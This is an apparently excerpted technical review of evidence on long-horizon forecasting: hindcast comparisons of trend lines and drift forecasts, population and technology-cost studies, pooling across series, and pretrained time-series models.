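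The trend's shape also depends on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so models could cross that range with little improvement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extensions of METR's measure give task lengths at 80% success that are 33 times those OpenAI finds in its own work.

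## Which approach has forecast better on real series?

A hindcast tests a method without requiring anyone to assume how the series behaves. The forecaster picks a past date, forecasts using only earlier data, and compares the forecast with what followed. Researchers have done this for thousands of series since the 1970s, but most tests cover horizons of six years or less, and the few with horizons of decades cover only a handful of separate periods. Researchers also use "trend" to mean different things. In some studies it is a fitted line, in others a line plus a deviation that fades over time, and in population studies it is usually the drift forecast under another name.

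### Contests of six years or less

Box–Jenkins models became popular in the early 1970s, after several studies found that they could forecast better than large econometric models. They did worse in later contests on business and economic data. Single exponential smoothing, which forecasts the same weighted average of past values for every future date, was more accurate on average than Box–Jenkins models in three large collections of series. Even repeating the last value, adjusted for the season, was slightly more accurate than they were. The result for exponential smoothing was odd because the method is a special case of the Box–Jenkins family, so a user who chose well within the family should at least have matched it.

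Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, looked for the step that made the Box–Jenkins method forecast poorly. They forecast all 1,001 series of the M1 competition up to 18 periods ahead, changing one step at a time. In the original competition, an expert had spent about an hour on each of 111 series. Their automatic program was about as accurate on the same 111. Removing the seasonal pattern before modelling and taking logarithms each helped slightly. An autoregression on one or two past values was at least as accurate as choosing a separate model for each series.

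The treatment of the trend affected accuracy most. Replacing differencing with a fitted straight line and modelling the remainder made forecasts slightly worse at short horizons and slightly better at long ones, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. Four methods that flatten the trend, including Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend, consistently beat differencing and nearly always beat the straight line. Modelling the remainder helped only when the trend was flattened, and an autoregressive moving-average model was then slightly more accurate than the corresponding smoothing method alone.

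These results concern the near future. The straight line had its advantage at 15 to 18 periods, which only the monthly series reached, so the "long" horizon was about a year and a half. The measure of error also favoured flatter trends. A forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low, but it can be too high by any amount, so an average of percentage errors penalises overshooting more heavily. One of the four flattening methods assumed no trend at all, which may be a good guess for next year's sales but would be a strange forecast of national income in fifty years.

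Inder and Snyder used 51 of the competition's series to compare a fixed trend with two that adapt. The fixed trend was the stationary-deviation forecast. One rival was Holt's method, and the other kept the growth rate constant and updated only the level:

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + b + αe_t

Here e_t is the latest one-period forecast error, and α is the share of it that moves the level permanently. The forecast is ℓ_T + hb, which is the drift forecast if α is one and a straight trend line if α is zero. Fitting α to the data therefore determines how much of each shock counts as permanent. The table gives the median percentage errors.

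| Periods ahead | Fixed line plus fading deviation | Adaptive level, constant growth | Holt's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 15.7 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| 18 | 21.2 | 25.1 | 24.4 |

The fixed line's apparent advantage at long horizons comes from the last two rows, which contain only monthly series. Among the 20 annual series, the adaptive level with constant growth was more accurate than the fixed line six years ahead in 65% of cases and less accurate in 20%, with ties in the rest. Holt's method had a median error of 7.5% on these series at six years, compared with 15.5% for the fixed line. The fixed line had lower median errors than Holt's method in the monthly series, but those forecasts were for 12 to 18 months ahead rather than six years.

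Inder and Snyder had expected the opposite, because a forecast that returns to its trend should do relatively better as the horizon grows. They concluded that many business and economic series have no long-run line to return to. Their levels shift permanently, while their growth rates change much less, and fitting Holt's method often gave a growth rate that did not adapt at all. The result comes from only twenty annual series, but it agrees with Diebold and Kilian's simulations, in which differencing was safer than estimating a trend and persistence from a short record. The adaptive level was more accurate more often, but when it was less accurate, its forecasts were sometimes far off, whereas the fixed line was rarely much worse than the adaptive level.

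### Choosing weights by rule

A forecaster can combine methods and vary their weights from one series to the next. Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, combined four forecasts: the last value, a least-squares line, Holt's method and Robert Brown's similar smoothing method. They wrote 99 rules that set the weights according to 18 features of a series, such as a sudden jump or a known cause pushing it upwards. The rules gave more weight to the least-squares line in long-range forecasts and to the last value in short-range ones.

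Their example of General Motors shows what judgement can add. The company's sales fell sharply in 1970, the last year before the forecast. A strike had cost it about a fifth of its annual sales, which a forecaster could learn from the news but not from the sales figures. A drift forecast would have carried the whole loss forward and also lowered the growth rate. Treating 1970 as an unusual year raised the forecast substantially.

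Collopy and Armstrong used 126 annual series from the M1 competition. The typical series had 21 values, and they held back the last six, leaving about 15 for fitting. They tested their forecasting rules on 90 series they had not used to write them, and compared the results with an equally weighted average of ordinary smoothing forecasts. The rules' median error was 13% lower than the average's one year ahead and 42% lower six years ahead. At six years, the equally weighted average was no better than a typical single method.

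The gain from Collopy and Armstrong's rules depended on the series. For series with a statistically significant trend, the rules reduced the error by 46% compared with repeating the last value. In the 22 series without a significant trend, Holt's method had a 50% larger error than repeating the last value, because it extrapolated trends that were not there. When Collopy and Armstrong did not know what drove a series, their rules did about as well as weighting the forecasts equally.

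These are annual series with short histories, so they resemble the ministry's data more closely than most. But the rules changed many things at once, and the test results don't show how much of the effect came from leaning towards a long-run line, damping it, or discounting a strange last value. The rules also won less regularly than the 42% suggests. In the last round of testing, which used fresh series, they beat equal weights six years ahead on 61% of the series. Collopy and Armstrong judged the features of the series themselves, and they acknowledged that forecasters had already studied these data so much that the rules might suit them unusually well.

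### Long records of economic data

Franses and Kleibergen used Nelson and Plosser's 14 well-known American series, extended to 1988, with about 80 to 120 annual values each. They fitted unit-root models and trend models without a unit root to the data up to 1976, 1970 and 1952, then forecast every remaining year, up to 12, 18 and 36 years ahead. Over the 42 combinations of series and period, the unit-root model was more accurate in 26 and the trend model in 10. In the other six, which model was more accurate depended on how they measured error.

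For income per person, the unit-root model did better in the 12-year and 36-year forecasts by both measures. For consumer prices, the trend model did better in all three periods. The comparison reports only which model did better, not by how much, so narrow and large wins count the same.

Their trend model estimated an intercept, a slope and one or more persistence terms together. Diebold and Kilian found this kind of model unreliable when persistence is high. The 26 wins are therefore evidence against estimating all these terms freely, even with 44 or more years of data, but they provide little evidence about extending a least-squares line. They are also not 26 independent tests, because all the series describe one country and the three forecast periods overlap and end in the same year.

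Franses and Kleibergen suggest that the trend changed during the forecast period and that a differenced (unit-root) model adapts faster. This could well explain their results one year ahead, where each forecast starts from the latest actual value. The differenced model was significantly better in 22 of the 42 one-year comparisons and significantly worse in one. But in the 36-year test, each forecast was made once, in 1952, and could not adapt to later changes. The differenced model's advantage there must come from its starting level or its assumed growth rate.

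Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, considered forecasts up to thirty years ahead. They expected simple linear and exponential trends to dominate at that range, and breaks at unknown dates to spoil the forecasts eventually. Their 90% intervals for output 10 and 15 years ahead almost always contained the actual values, which is encouraging for the drift forecast. However, they judged the fit from graphs, and 90% intervals that almost never miss may be wider than necessary. The result also doesn't show whether the drift forecast is more accurate than a trend line.

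### A century of British income

Clements and Hendry compared trend-line and drift forecasts on their record of British national income from 1870 to 1993. The trend line was more accurate over 75 and 100 years, and the drift forecast was more accurate over 25 and 50. A hundred-year forecast that ends in 1993 can use only the 24 years of data up to 1893, so this is one of the few real tests in which the horizon is much longer than the record.

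It is still only one test, and the formulas from earlier sections imply that it is weak evidence. With 24 observations, a horizon of 100 years and normally distributed shocks, the trend line would be closer to the final outcome than the drift forecast about 72% of the time if income were trend-stationary with independent deviations. If income were a random walk with drift, the trend line would still be closer about 43% of the time, because both forecasts miss by so much at that horizon. One win for the trend line therefore multiplies the odds in favour of trend-stationarity by only about 1.7, and by less if deviations are persistent.

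Clements and Hendry then moved the starting date forward a year at a time, beginning with 50 years of data, and refitted the models at each step. They added a trend model with persistent deviations and a drift model with a moving-average term. No model was best at every horizon. The simple trend line was the least accurate of the four up to about 50 years ahead, while the trend with persistent deviations stayed competitive with the drift models. Beyond 50 years, both trend models were more accurate than both drift models.

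The change in ranking is what one would expect if British income returned to a line very slowly, but there are fewer forecasts at the long horizons where the ranking changes. There were around seventy forecasts one year ahead and only one seventy years ahead. Every forecast of more than 50 years started between 1919 and the early 1940s and ended after 1969. The long-range part of the test is in effect a single comparison from one country, in which income in the last quarter of the data lay closer to a line fitted before the Second World War than to a drift forecast from the same date.

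In a similar example from 1995, the economist Chad Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The line missed by only about 5%, despite the Depression and a world war in between. Stock and Watson's lines, fitted to single decades, had done far worse over shorter periods. Having fifty years of data probably helped Jones, but with one country and one pair of dates, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy was due to the method and how much to luck.

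### Series without a trend

The broadest recent test is Lunsford and West's 2026 journal article. It allows a related comparison on the 44 series they call plausibly non-stationary, such as interest rates and investment shares, although it includes no trend lines. These series have no obvious slope, so the past average takes the place of the trend line. An autoregression forecasts that average plus a deviation that fades over time, and a forecast that repeats the last value corresponds to a drift forecast with zero drift.

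The table uses the Winkler score, which penalises wide intervals and misses, so lower is better. Each figure is a median from the 2024 version by Lunsford and West, relative to the simplest constant-mean model, which scores 1.00. The first row combines that model's point forecast with Müller and Watson's wider interval, so it allows a fairer comparison with the other two rows.

| Forecast | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
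|---|---|---|---|
| Past average | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Autoregression | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Last value | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

At ten years, the last value and the autoregression, which both use today's value, scored much better than the average. By 50 years, the last value had lost its advantage and the autoregression had only a small one. The last value's scores also varied more at 50 years, with the middle half running from 0.65 to 1.29, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 for the autoregression.

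These results fit the theory of fading deviations well, though the deviations fade more slowly than early advocates of trend lines had in mind. For persistent series, today's deviation was very useful in forecasts covering a decade and somewhat useful in those covering 25 years. But the forecasts were of averages over the whole horizon, including the early years, so the table overstates how well today's value predicts the final year alone.

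### Population forecasts

Demographers are better placed than economists to test long-range forecasts because they have comparable records for many places and know how old forecasts turned out. Smith and Sincich (1992) tested eight methods on American states in *Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states*. The forecasts started from five dates between 1955 and 1980 and extended up to 20 years ahead, although only three of the dates were early enough for a 20-year comparison.

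Linear extrapolation, as demographers use the term, adds the average yearly gain over the last ten years to the latest population, so it is a drift forecast in numbers of people rather than a fitted line. Exponential extrapolation does the same with logarithms. The ARIMA model also differences the series once, but it adds a correction for the latest change and uses all the data since 1900. The table compares these with two more elaborate methods. The Census Bureau projects births, deaths and migration separately for each age group and sex, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis ties migration to forecasts of employment. The figures are average absolute errors in percent.

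| Method | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 years of data | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Exponential, 10 years of data | 3.9 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| ARIMA, data since 1900 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Census Bureau | 3.7 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| Employment-based | 4.0 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 12.8 |

All the methods except exponential growth had similar accuracy. Methods that used demographic detail or modeled employment were no more accurate than adding the same number of people every year. An earlier study by Paul Voss and colleagues, in 1981, also found that an ARIMA model forecast state populations about as accurately as several other methods.

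Exponential extrapolation failed because it projected too much growth where growth had been rapid. Its 20-year forecasts were 7.8% too high on average, while the linear ones were 1.9% too low and the ARIMA ones 6.0% too low. A few very fast-growing states accounted for most of the exponential method's error. When Smith squared the errors before averaging, which gives large errors more weight, the typical 20-year error was 33.0% for exponential extrapolation and 14.3% for linear.

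Ten years of fast percentage growth is a poor guide to the next twenty when the growth comes from a wave of migration. Extrapolating logarithms, as forecasters of income normally do, can therefore mislead, because it assumes that percentage growth will continue at the same rate. But this doesn't show that income should be forecast in dollars instead of percentages. A state can attract people only from somewhere else, whereas an economy's growth has no such obvious limit.

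The table shows how the error of a drift forecast grows with the horizon, but not whether a least-squares line would have done better, because every trend method in it is a kind of drift forecast. Smith and Sincich (1991) found in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Length of Forecast Horizon* that the errors of several simple methods rose roughly in a straight line with the horizon. The formula for a random walk with a drift estimated from ten changes gives much the same pattern, with typical errors at 10, 15 and 20 years of 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8 times the error at five years. For the linear method, the actual ratios were 1.7, 2.3 and 3.2.

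### How much population history to use

The ARIMA model had at least 45 more years of data than the linear method, but its 20-year forecasts were no more accurate. If the growth rate had been constant, estimating the drift from 60 changes instead of 10 would have reduced the typical 20-year error by about a third. The growth rate probably changed, so the older data added as much bias as they removed noise.

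According to Smith, Smith and Sincich found in 1990 that simple methods generally needed only ten years of data to reach their best accuracy, and that five years were too few. A forecaster could therefore use a record half as long as the forecast period without losing accuracy by ignoring older data.

Smith and Tayman (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Forecasts*, used four ARIMA models to forecast the populations of Florida, Maine, Ohio and Wyoming from 1950, 1960 and 1970. They varied the record from 10 to 50 years and the horizon from 10 to 30. Two of the models differenced the series once, and so forecast growth along roughly a straight line. The other two differenced it twice, which lets the yearly gain keep rising or falling.

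| | Differenced once | Differenced twice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a longer record on average error | Larger error | Smaller error |
| Average bias | Too low | Too high |
| Accuracy with 10 years of data | Much better | Much worse |
| Accuracy with 50 years of data | About the same | About the same |

Differencing twice hurt accuracy mainly when records were short. With 50 years of data, it did little harm to accuracy but still made the ranges around the forecasts much wider.

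The finding that a longer record made the once-differenced models worse comes mostly from Florida. The state gained about 46,000 people a year in the first half of the century and 264,000 a year in the second. A forecaster in 1950 who averaged the previous fifty years' growth would have projected less than a fifth of the growth that followed. Using only the most recent decade would have given a better forecast. In the other three states, the length of the record made little difference to these models. Each average in the study covers only 12 forecasts, so one state can determine the result.

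Short records have also done well outside demography. *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections* tests forecasts of the number of doctors five years ahead, made from 14 starting years. The average error was 1.9% with a five-year record, 3.0% with ten years and 4.2% with fifteen. The forecasts cover one profession over overlapping periods, and the latest trend has little time to change in five years.

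By the formula for a wandering slope, a ten-year window is best when the growth rate typically moves each year by about a sixth of the size of an ordinary yearly shock, so these results don't make ten years a general rule. In an economy with yearly shocks of 3%, growth would have to wander by half a percentage point a year, or about 3.7 points over fifty years. Some state populations have behaved like that, but few rich economies have.

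### Why the rankings conflict

The results from the short contests and the long records seem to conflict on fixed trends. A fixed trend did badly six years ahead in Inder and Snyder's annual series and up to 36 years ahead in Franses and Kleibergen's, but it did well at horizons beyond 50 years for British income. Part of the conflict disappears when the horizon is compared with the length of the record, as the table does for the longest forecast in each study. For Inder and Snyder, the table uses the typical length of the annual series in the M1 competition as the record length.

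| Study | Longest horizon | Record used | Horizon divided by record | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inder and Snyder, annual series | 6 years | About 15 years | 0.4 | Adaptive level |
| Franses and Kleibergen | 36 years | 44 to 84 years | 0.4 to 0.8 | Unit-root model |
| Smith | 20 years | 10 years | 2 | Linear drift over exponential |
| Smith and Tayman | 30 years | 10 years | 3 | One difference over two |
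| Clements and Hendry | 100 years | 24 years | 4 | Trend line over drift |

The ministry's forecast horizon is 2.5 times the length of its record. In both studies where the fixed trend forecast worse, the horizon was shorter than the record, and much of the initial deviation from the trend could have remained at the end. The population studies have a comparable ratio of horizon to record, but they compare one drift forecast with another. Only the hundred-year forecast of British income compares a bare trend line with the drift forecast at a ratio above two, and that single result would not be very surprising even if income were a random walk.

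The studies' results are more consistent about which forecasts to avoid. Forecasts that extended a steep slope from a few recent years without limit did badly in the M1 competition and on state populations, whether the slope came from differencing twice or from compounding a high growth rate. Among the more restrained methods, the differences in error were often small compared with the errors themselves. Twenty years ahead, the linear and ARIMA forecasts of state populations both had average errors above 11%, and those averages differed by 0.2 percentage points.

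## Can other series make up for a short history?

A record of fifteen yearly values gives a forecaster one trend but no way to check how far such trends usually miss. Fifty comparable records give thousands of past forecasts to check. The forecaster can take the slope from the series itself and estimate the typical size of the error from the others, or use the others to help estimate the slope too. How much this helps depends on how similar the series are and on whether their forecasts tend to miss at the same time.

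### Pooling the errors of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, pooled forecast errors from many technologies to estimate how far off a forecast for any one of them might be. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer, and many of the records had only 15 or 20 values. They applied the drift forecast to the logarithm of cost, which generalizes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

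The cost of computer memory is far more volatile than the cost of milk, so Farmer and Lafond had to put the errors on a common scale before pooling them. If the drift comes from the last m yearly changes, each with variance σ², future shocks and the error in the drift again give a forecast-error variance of

σ²(h + h²/m)

The forecaster does not know σ², and has to replace it with s², the variance of the same m changes around their own average. Dividing the squared error by s² instead of σ² makes it larger on average, because five changes are sometimes much alike by chance, which gives a very small s². If the shocks are normally distributed, (m − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(m − 3). Since s² is also independent of the forecast error, the expected normalised squared error is

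(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead with m = 5, future shocks contribute 10 and the error in the drift contributes 20. Multiplying their sum by the factor in front, which is 2, gives a total of 60. With m = 20, the two parts are 10 and 5 and the factor is 1.12, so the total is about 17. The typical miss is the square root of the total, which is 7.7 times the estimated yearly volatility with five changes and 4.1 times with twenty.

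Neither the drift nor the volatility of the technology appears in the formula. If the forecaster divides each error by s and by √(h + h²/m), all the errors should follow the same Student distribution, whatever the technology or horizon. The forecaster can therefore check short records from different technologies together.

Farmer and Lafond set m to 5 to get as many hindcasts as possible. They started from every year with five earlier changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 hindcasts. Most of these overlap, so they are not independent tests. To allow for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many copies of the whole data set, ran the same hindcasts on each, and compared the results with the real ones.

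The actual errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula implies, but the mean squared errors were roughly twice as large as it predicts.

### Correlated changes

To explain the larger errors, Farmer and Lafond let each yearly change contain this year's shock plus a share θ of last year's. Unusually fast progress then tends to continue for another year. For long records and long horizons, this multiplies the error variance by about

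(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63 the factor is 1.9, and the model matched both the size and the distribution of the errors.

Some of this correlation probably comes from how people record costs. Many yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes correlated, with θ close to 0.27. Farmer and Lafond also found an average θ of 0.27 across the individual records, after leaving out eight extreme estimates. But a θ of 0.27 raises the error variance by only half, and their tests rejected 0.25. They chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors, so it is safer to treat it as a correction that makes the ranges wide enough than as a measured property of technologies. It may also include the effect of slow changes in the rate of progress, which forecasters cannot distinguish from correlated shocks in short records.

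The correction changes the range much more than the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond kept the plain drift forecast because allowing for the correlation reduced its errors by only a few percent. For solar panels, their data had 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with a yearly volatility of 15%. Their median forecast for 2030 works out at about $0.15, with a 5% probability that the price would be higher than in 2013. If the changes were uncorrelated, that probability would be about 1%.

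Pooling also provides a check on volatility, which is hard to estimate from a few changes. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also fluctuated more, and a straight line fitted to the data explained 87% of the variation in volatility. For a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year, that line gives a yearly volatility of about 10%, so a forecaster has reason to doubt an estimate of 2% based on five data points.

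### How far to trust the pooled errors

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, at the 10% level, over the whole record. These included nuclear power, crude oil and maize. A forecaster partway through the record could not have made this selection, because it depends on what happened later. It probably removed technologies whose costs stopped falling or rose again, which would have produced large errors. When Farmer and Lafond removed half of the remaining technologies at random, the errors grew with the horizon in the same way, but this cannot show how the 13 would have behaved. Even among the technologies they kept, progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be slower than forecast.

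The evidence at twenty years is also much more limited than one would expect from the total of 6,391 hindcasts. A twenty-year hindcast needs at least 26 yearly values, and only nine of the 53 records were that long. American milk, with 79 values, supplied nearly half of the twenty-year hindcasts and about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond got similar results overall when they weighted each technology equally, but the twenty-year hindcasts still came from only nine technologies.

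About three quarters of the technologies were chemicals, and many of those records came from a single book published in 1972. Costs across the chemical industry probably rose and fell together, so the records provide fewer independent tests than there are records.

The model gives each technology its own drift and volatility but uses the same θ for all of them. If θ differs between technologies, the forecast ranges can be right on average but too narrow for some technologies and too wide for others. Farmer and Lafond thought θ probably does differ, but their records were too short to measure the differences.

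### Comparison with the trend line

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had already run hindcasts on 62 technologies from much the same database, with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted a least-squares line to all the data before each forecast date and extended it without shifting it to pass through the last value. Recent costs for solar electricity were above the line, so their forecast begins with a sharp one-year fall in cost. They knew they could have started from the last value, but kept the line because forecasters traditionally used it and it gave "more stable errors".

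Farmer and Lafond report that the drift forecast was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. This is good evidence for using the latest deviation from the trend line when forecasting the next few years, but much weaker evidence that costs have a unit root, because the drift forecast also does well at short horizons when deviations fade slowly. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that most of their records are too short for a useful unit-root test. The two studies also used different amounts of past data and measured errors differently, so comparing their published results does not show which method is better twenty years ahead.

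Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors differed between technologies by about ten times as much as they differed between the formulas tested. A forecaster may therefore misjudge the range more seriously by picking the wrong group of comparable series than by picking a slightly inferior formula.

### The best number of past changes

Farmer and Lafond also varied the window length, m. The normalised errors kept falling as m rose to 16, about as fast as they would if each technology's average rate of progress were constant. They concluded that the longest available window was best, although fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test values of m above 16. For state populations, by contrast, ten years of data had been enough.

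A longer window reduces normalised errors by more than it improves the forecast itself, because it also gives a better estimate of volatility. The table separates the two effects for forecasts ten years ahead, using the formula for uncorrelated changes.

| Past changes used | Squared error relative to true variance | Squared error relative to estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 8 | 22.5 | 31.5 |
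| 16 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 15 | 16.8 |

Using 16 changes instead of 5 reduces the normalised error by 69%, but the forecast's actual squared error by only 46%. That is still a large gain and supports using the whole record when it covers only fifteen or twenty years.

### Experience curves

Instead of extrapolating cost over time, a forecaster can relate it to how much of the product people have made. In 1936, Theodore Wright observed that the cost of aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. This relationship is called an *experience curve*, or Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested it on 51 technologies, nearly all of them from Farmer and Lafond's set. Their model relates yearly changes:

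change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + shock

For solar panels, ω was −0.38, which means that each doubling of cumulative production reduced the price by about 23%.

In the hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues gave the experience curve the actual future values of production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, it was only slightly more accurate than the drift forecast. Nagy and colleagues had found a similar result with fitted lines, where Wright's law forecast best and the time trend was close behind.

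Cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate, which makes it almost interchangeable with time. For solar panels, the log of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Multiplying this by −0.38, the slope of log price on log cumulative production, gives −0.121, the same as the average yearly change in log price. Adding up production also smooths out its fluctuations. If production grows by 10% a year and its growth rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points. With so little variation in that growth rate, the data can hardly distinguish the effect of production from the effect of time.

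The two forecasts differ when the growth of production is about to change. If the growth of cumulative solar production halved, the experience curve would put the price after ten years at 55% of its starting level instead of 30%, while the drift forecast would still be 30%. The experience curve is therefore more useful for judging a policy that raises or cuts production, provided that production causes the cost to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that they cannot establish this from their data, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

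The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison that tested experts and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws on six energy technologies. The experts and both kinds of model tended to predict slower falls in cost than occurred. Farmer and Lafond's long-range hindcasts erred in the opposite direction, so the bias found in one group of technologies may not carry over to another.

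### Borrowing part of the slope

In these technology studies, each forecast still uses the slope of its own series. A *hierarchical model* treats the slopes, or other features of the series, as draws from a common distribution and uses all the series to estimate that distribution. This moves the estimate for a series with little data towards the group average.

In the simplest version, the weight on a country's own average growth is

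B/(B + σ²/T)

where B is the variance of true growth rates between countries, σ² is the variance of yearly shocks and T is the number of yearly changes. Suppose growth averages 2% across countries, and one country has grown by 5% a year for twenty years, with yearly shocks of 3%. The standard error of its average growth is 0.67 percentage points. If true growth rates also vary between countries by 0.67 points, the weight is one half and the estimate is 3.5%. Over fifty years, that multiplies income by 5.8 instead of 12. If the average for the group is known exactly, the typical forecast error falls from 40% to 32%. The rest of the error comes mostly from future shocks and from the half of the slope that the country's own data still have to supply.

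Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, apply a richer version to 113 countries. They split the logarithm of each country's income per person into two parts:

income = common path + country's gap from the path

The common path is a random walk whose average growth rate can wander for decades, so its shocks are permanent. The gaps are stationary, so every country is expected eventually to grow along the common path. A forecaster of a single series has to choose between a unit root and fading deviations, but the model uses both, the first for the world and the second for each country. It also looks for groups of countries whose gaps move together.

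The gaps fade very slowly. In the 2019 working paper, the source of the figures here, Müller and colleagues estimated a median half-life of about 200 years for countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and more than 300 years for its members. At a steady rate of decline, a gap with a half-life of 200 years would still be 84% of its original size after fifty years. No one could detect such slow convergence from a single country's record, and even with all 113 countries, the estimates depend partly on the range of half-lives that Müller and colleagues considered plausible beforehand.

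They also forecast each country from its own data alone to see what pooling changed. These forecasts mostly extended the country's past growth. The median forecast for South Korea put its income per person at more than six times the American level in a hundred years, and the Central African Republic kept getting poorer. The pooled model moved both forecasts closer to the common path. It also gave narrower ranges for most countries.

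The ranges remained wide. For the United States, the 67% interval for average growth over fifty years was 0.6% to 2.7% a year, which would multiply income by about 1.3 to 3.8. Much of this uncertainty is about the common path, and adding more countries does little to reduce it. The average correlation between two countries' fifty-year changes in income was 0.59. If every pair had exactly that correlation, 113 countries would carry as much information about average growth as 1.7 independent ones. The data also hardly changed the initial assumption about how much the common growth rate varies, so that assumption largely determines the width of the range.

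Müller and colleagues checked their ranges by refitting the model to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and forecasting 20 to 40 years ahead. In the forecasts from 1977, about half of the countries' gaps ended in the lowest quarter of the forecast distribution, where only a quarter should have been. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably well calibrated. Because the test periods overlap and the countries share many shocks, the tests are modest evidence that the ranges are about right. They do not show that pooled forecasts have smaller errors than single-country ones.

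### Models pretrained on many series

A *pretrained forecasting model*, also called a time-series foundation model, extends pooling to series that may have nothing in common with the one being forecast. Developers train a large neural network on a very big collection of series. Given the history of a new series, the network then produces a forecast without further fitting, which is called *zero-shot* forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that the usual approach of estimating a model for each data set is difficult when the series is short.

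The closest test to the ministry's problem uses death rates. In *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates*, Petnehazi, Gall and colleagues (2025) used Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM to forecast yearly rates for 111 ages in 50 national data sets. They compared these forecasts with those from ordinary methods, including the Lee–Carter model, a standard in demography that projects a single national index of mortality as a random walk. They also trained a version of Chronos, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences) on mortality data from all the countries together. The table gives median percentage errors.

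| Method | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, small version | 7.8 | 12.6 | 22.9 |
| TimesFM | 11.4 | 15.5 | 23.8 |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 10.9 | 13.9 | 19.4 |
| Lee–Carter | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| Chronos, further trained on mortality | 9.9 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| Random forest trained on mortality | 7.7 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| LSTM trained on mortality | 9.2 | 12.2 | 20.6 |

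Five years ahead, the pretrained Chronos was clearly more accurate than the ordinary methods, but twenty years ahead it was less accurate than exponential smoothing and Lee–Carter. The random forest and the Chronos model further trained on mortality data were much more accurate at that range, while the LSTM roughly matched Lee–Carter. Records of the same quantity in other countries can therefore be more useful than a huge collection of unrelated series, but the gain depends on the model. The results for the three models trained on mortality may slightly overstate their accuracy, because the training data for some countries overlapped in time with the test period for others. All the tests covered a single period, the most recent years.

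Only about a quarter of these countries had fewer than 62 years of data. Pretrained models did relatively poorly for the countries with the shortest records, where they might have been expected to help most.

Part of the trouble may be how foundation models treat trends. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, compared small versions of Chronos with simpler methods on 36 real series. Chronos had the lowest average error overall, but on the half of the series with stronger trends its advantage over exponential smoothing was not statistically significant. Cherif then made artificial series with known trends and forecast them 24 periods ahead. The Chronos forecasts rose at only 80% of the correct slope when the true trend was a straight line, and at 36% when it was exponential. Exponential smoothing came close to the correct slope in both cases.

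Chronos thus also shrinks the slope, but towards zero, not towards the average growth of similar series. This helps when an apparent trend is mostly noise but does harm when the growth is real. Taking logarithms first should reduce the problem for exponential growth. But if the forecast still rose at only 80% of the correct slope, a country growing by 3% a year would be 35% richer after fifty years than forecast.

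The ranges from these models also need checking. In Cherif's tests on real series, ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 77% for one version of Chronos and 58% for the other. Cherif tested only small versions, and larger ones may do better.

None of these evaluations forecasts several decades ahead from about twenty yearly values, and there may be no published test that does. A fair test would be difficult to run. A hindcast from 1980 should use only what people knew in 1980, but a model pretrained on recent data may already have learned from the later history of the same series, or of others that moved with it. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) discusses this kind of leakage. For a fifty-year hindcast, the developers would have to retrain the model on data that ended fifty years ago.
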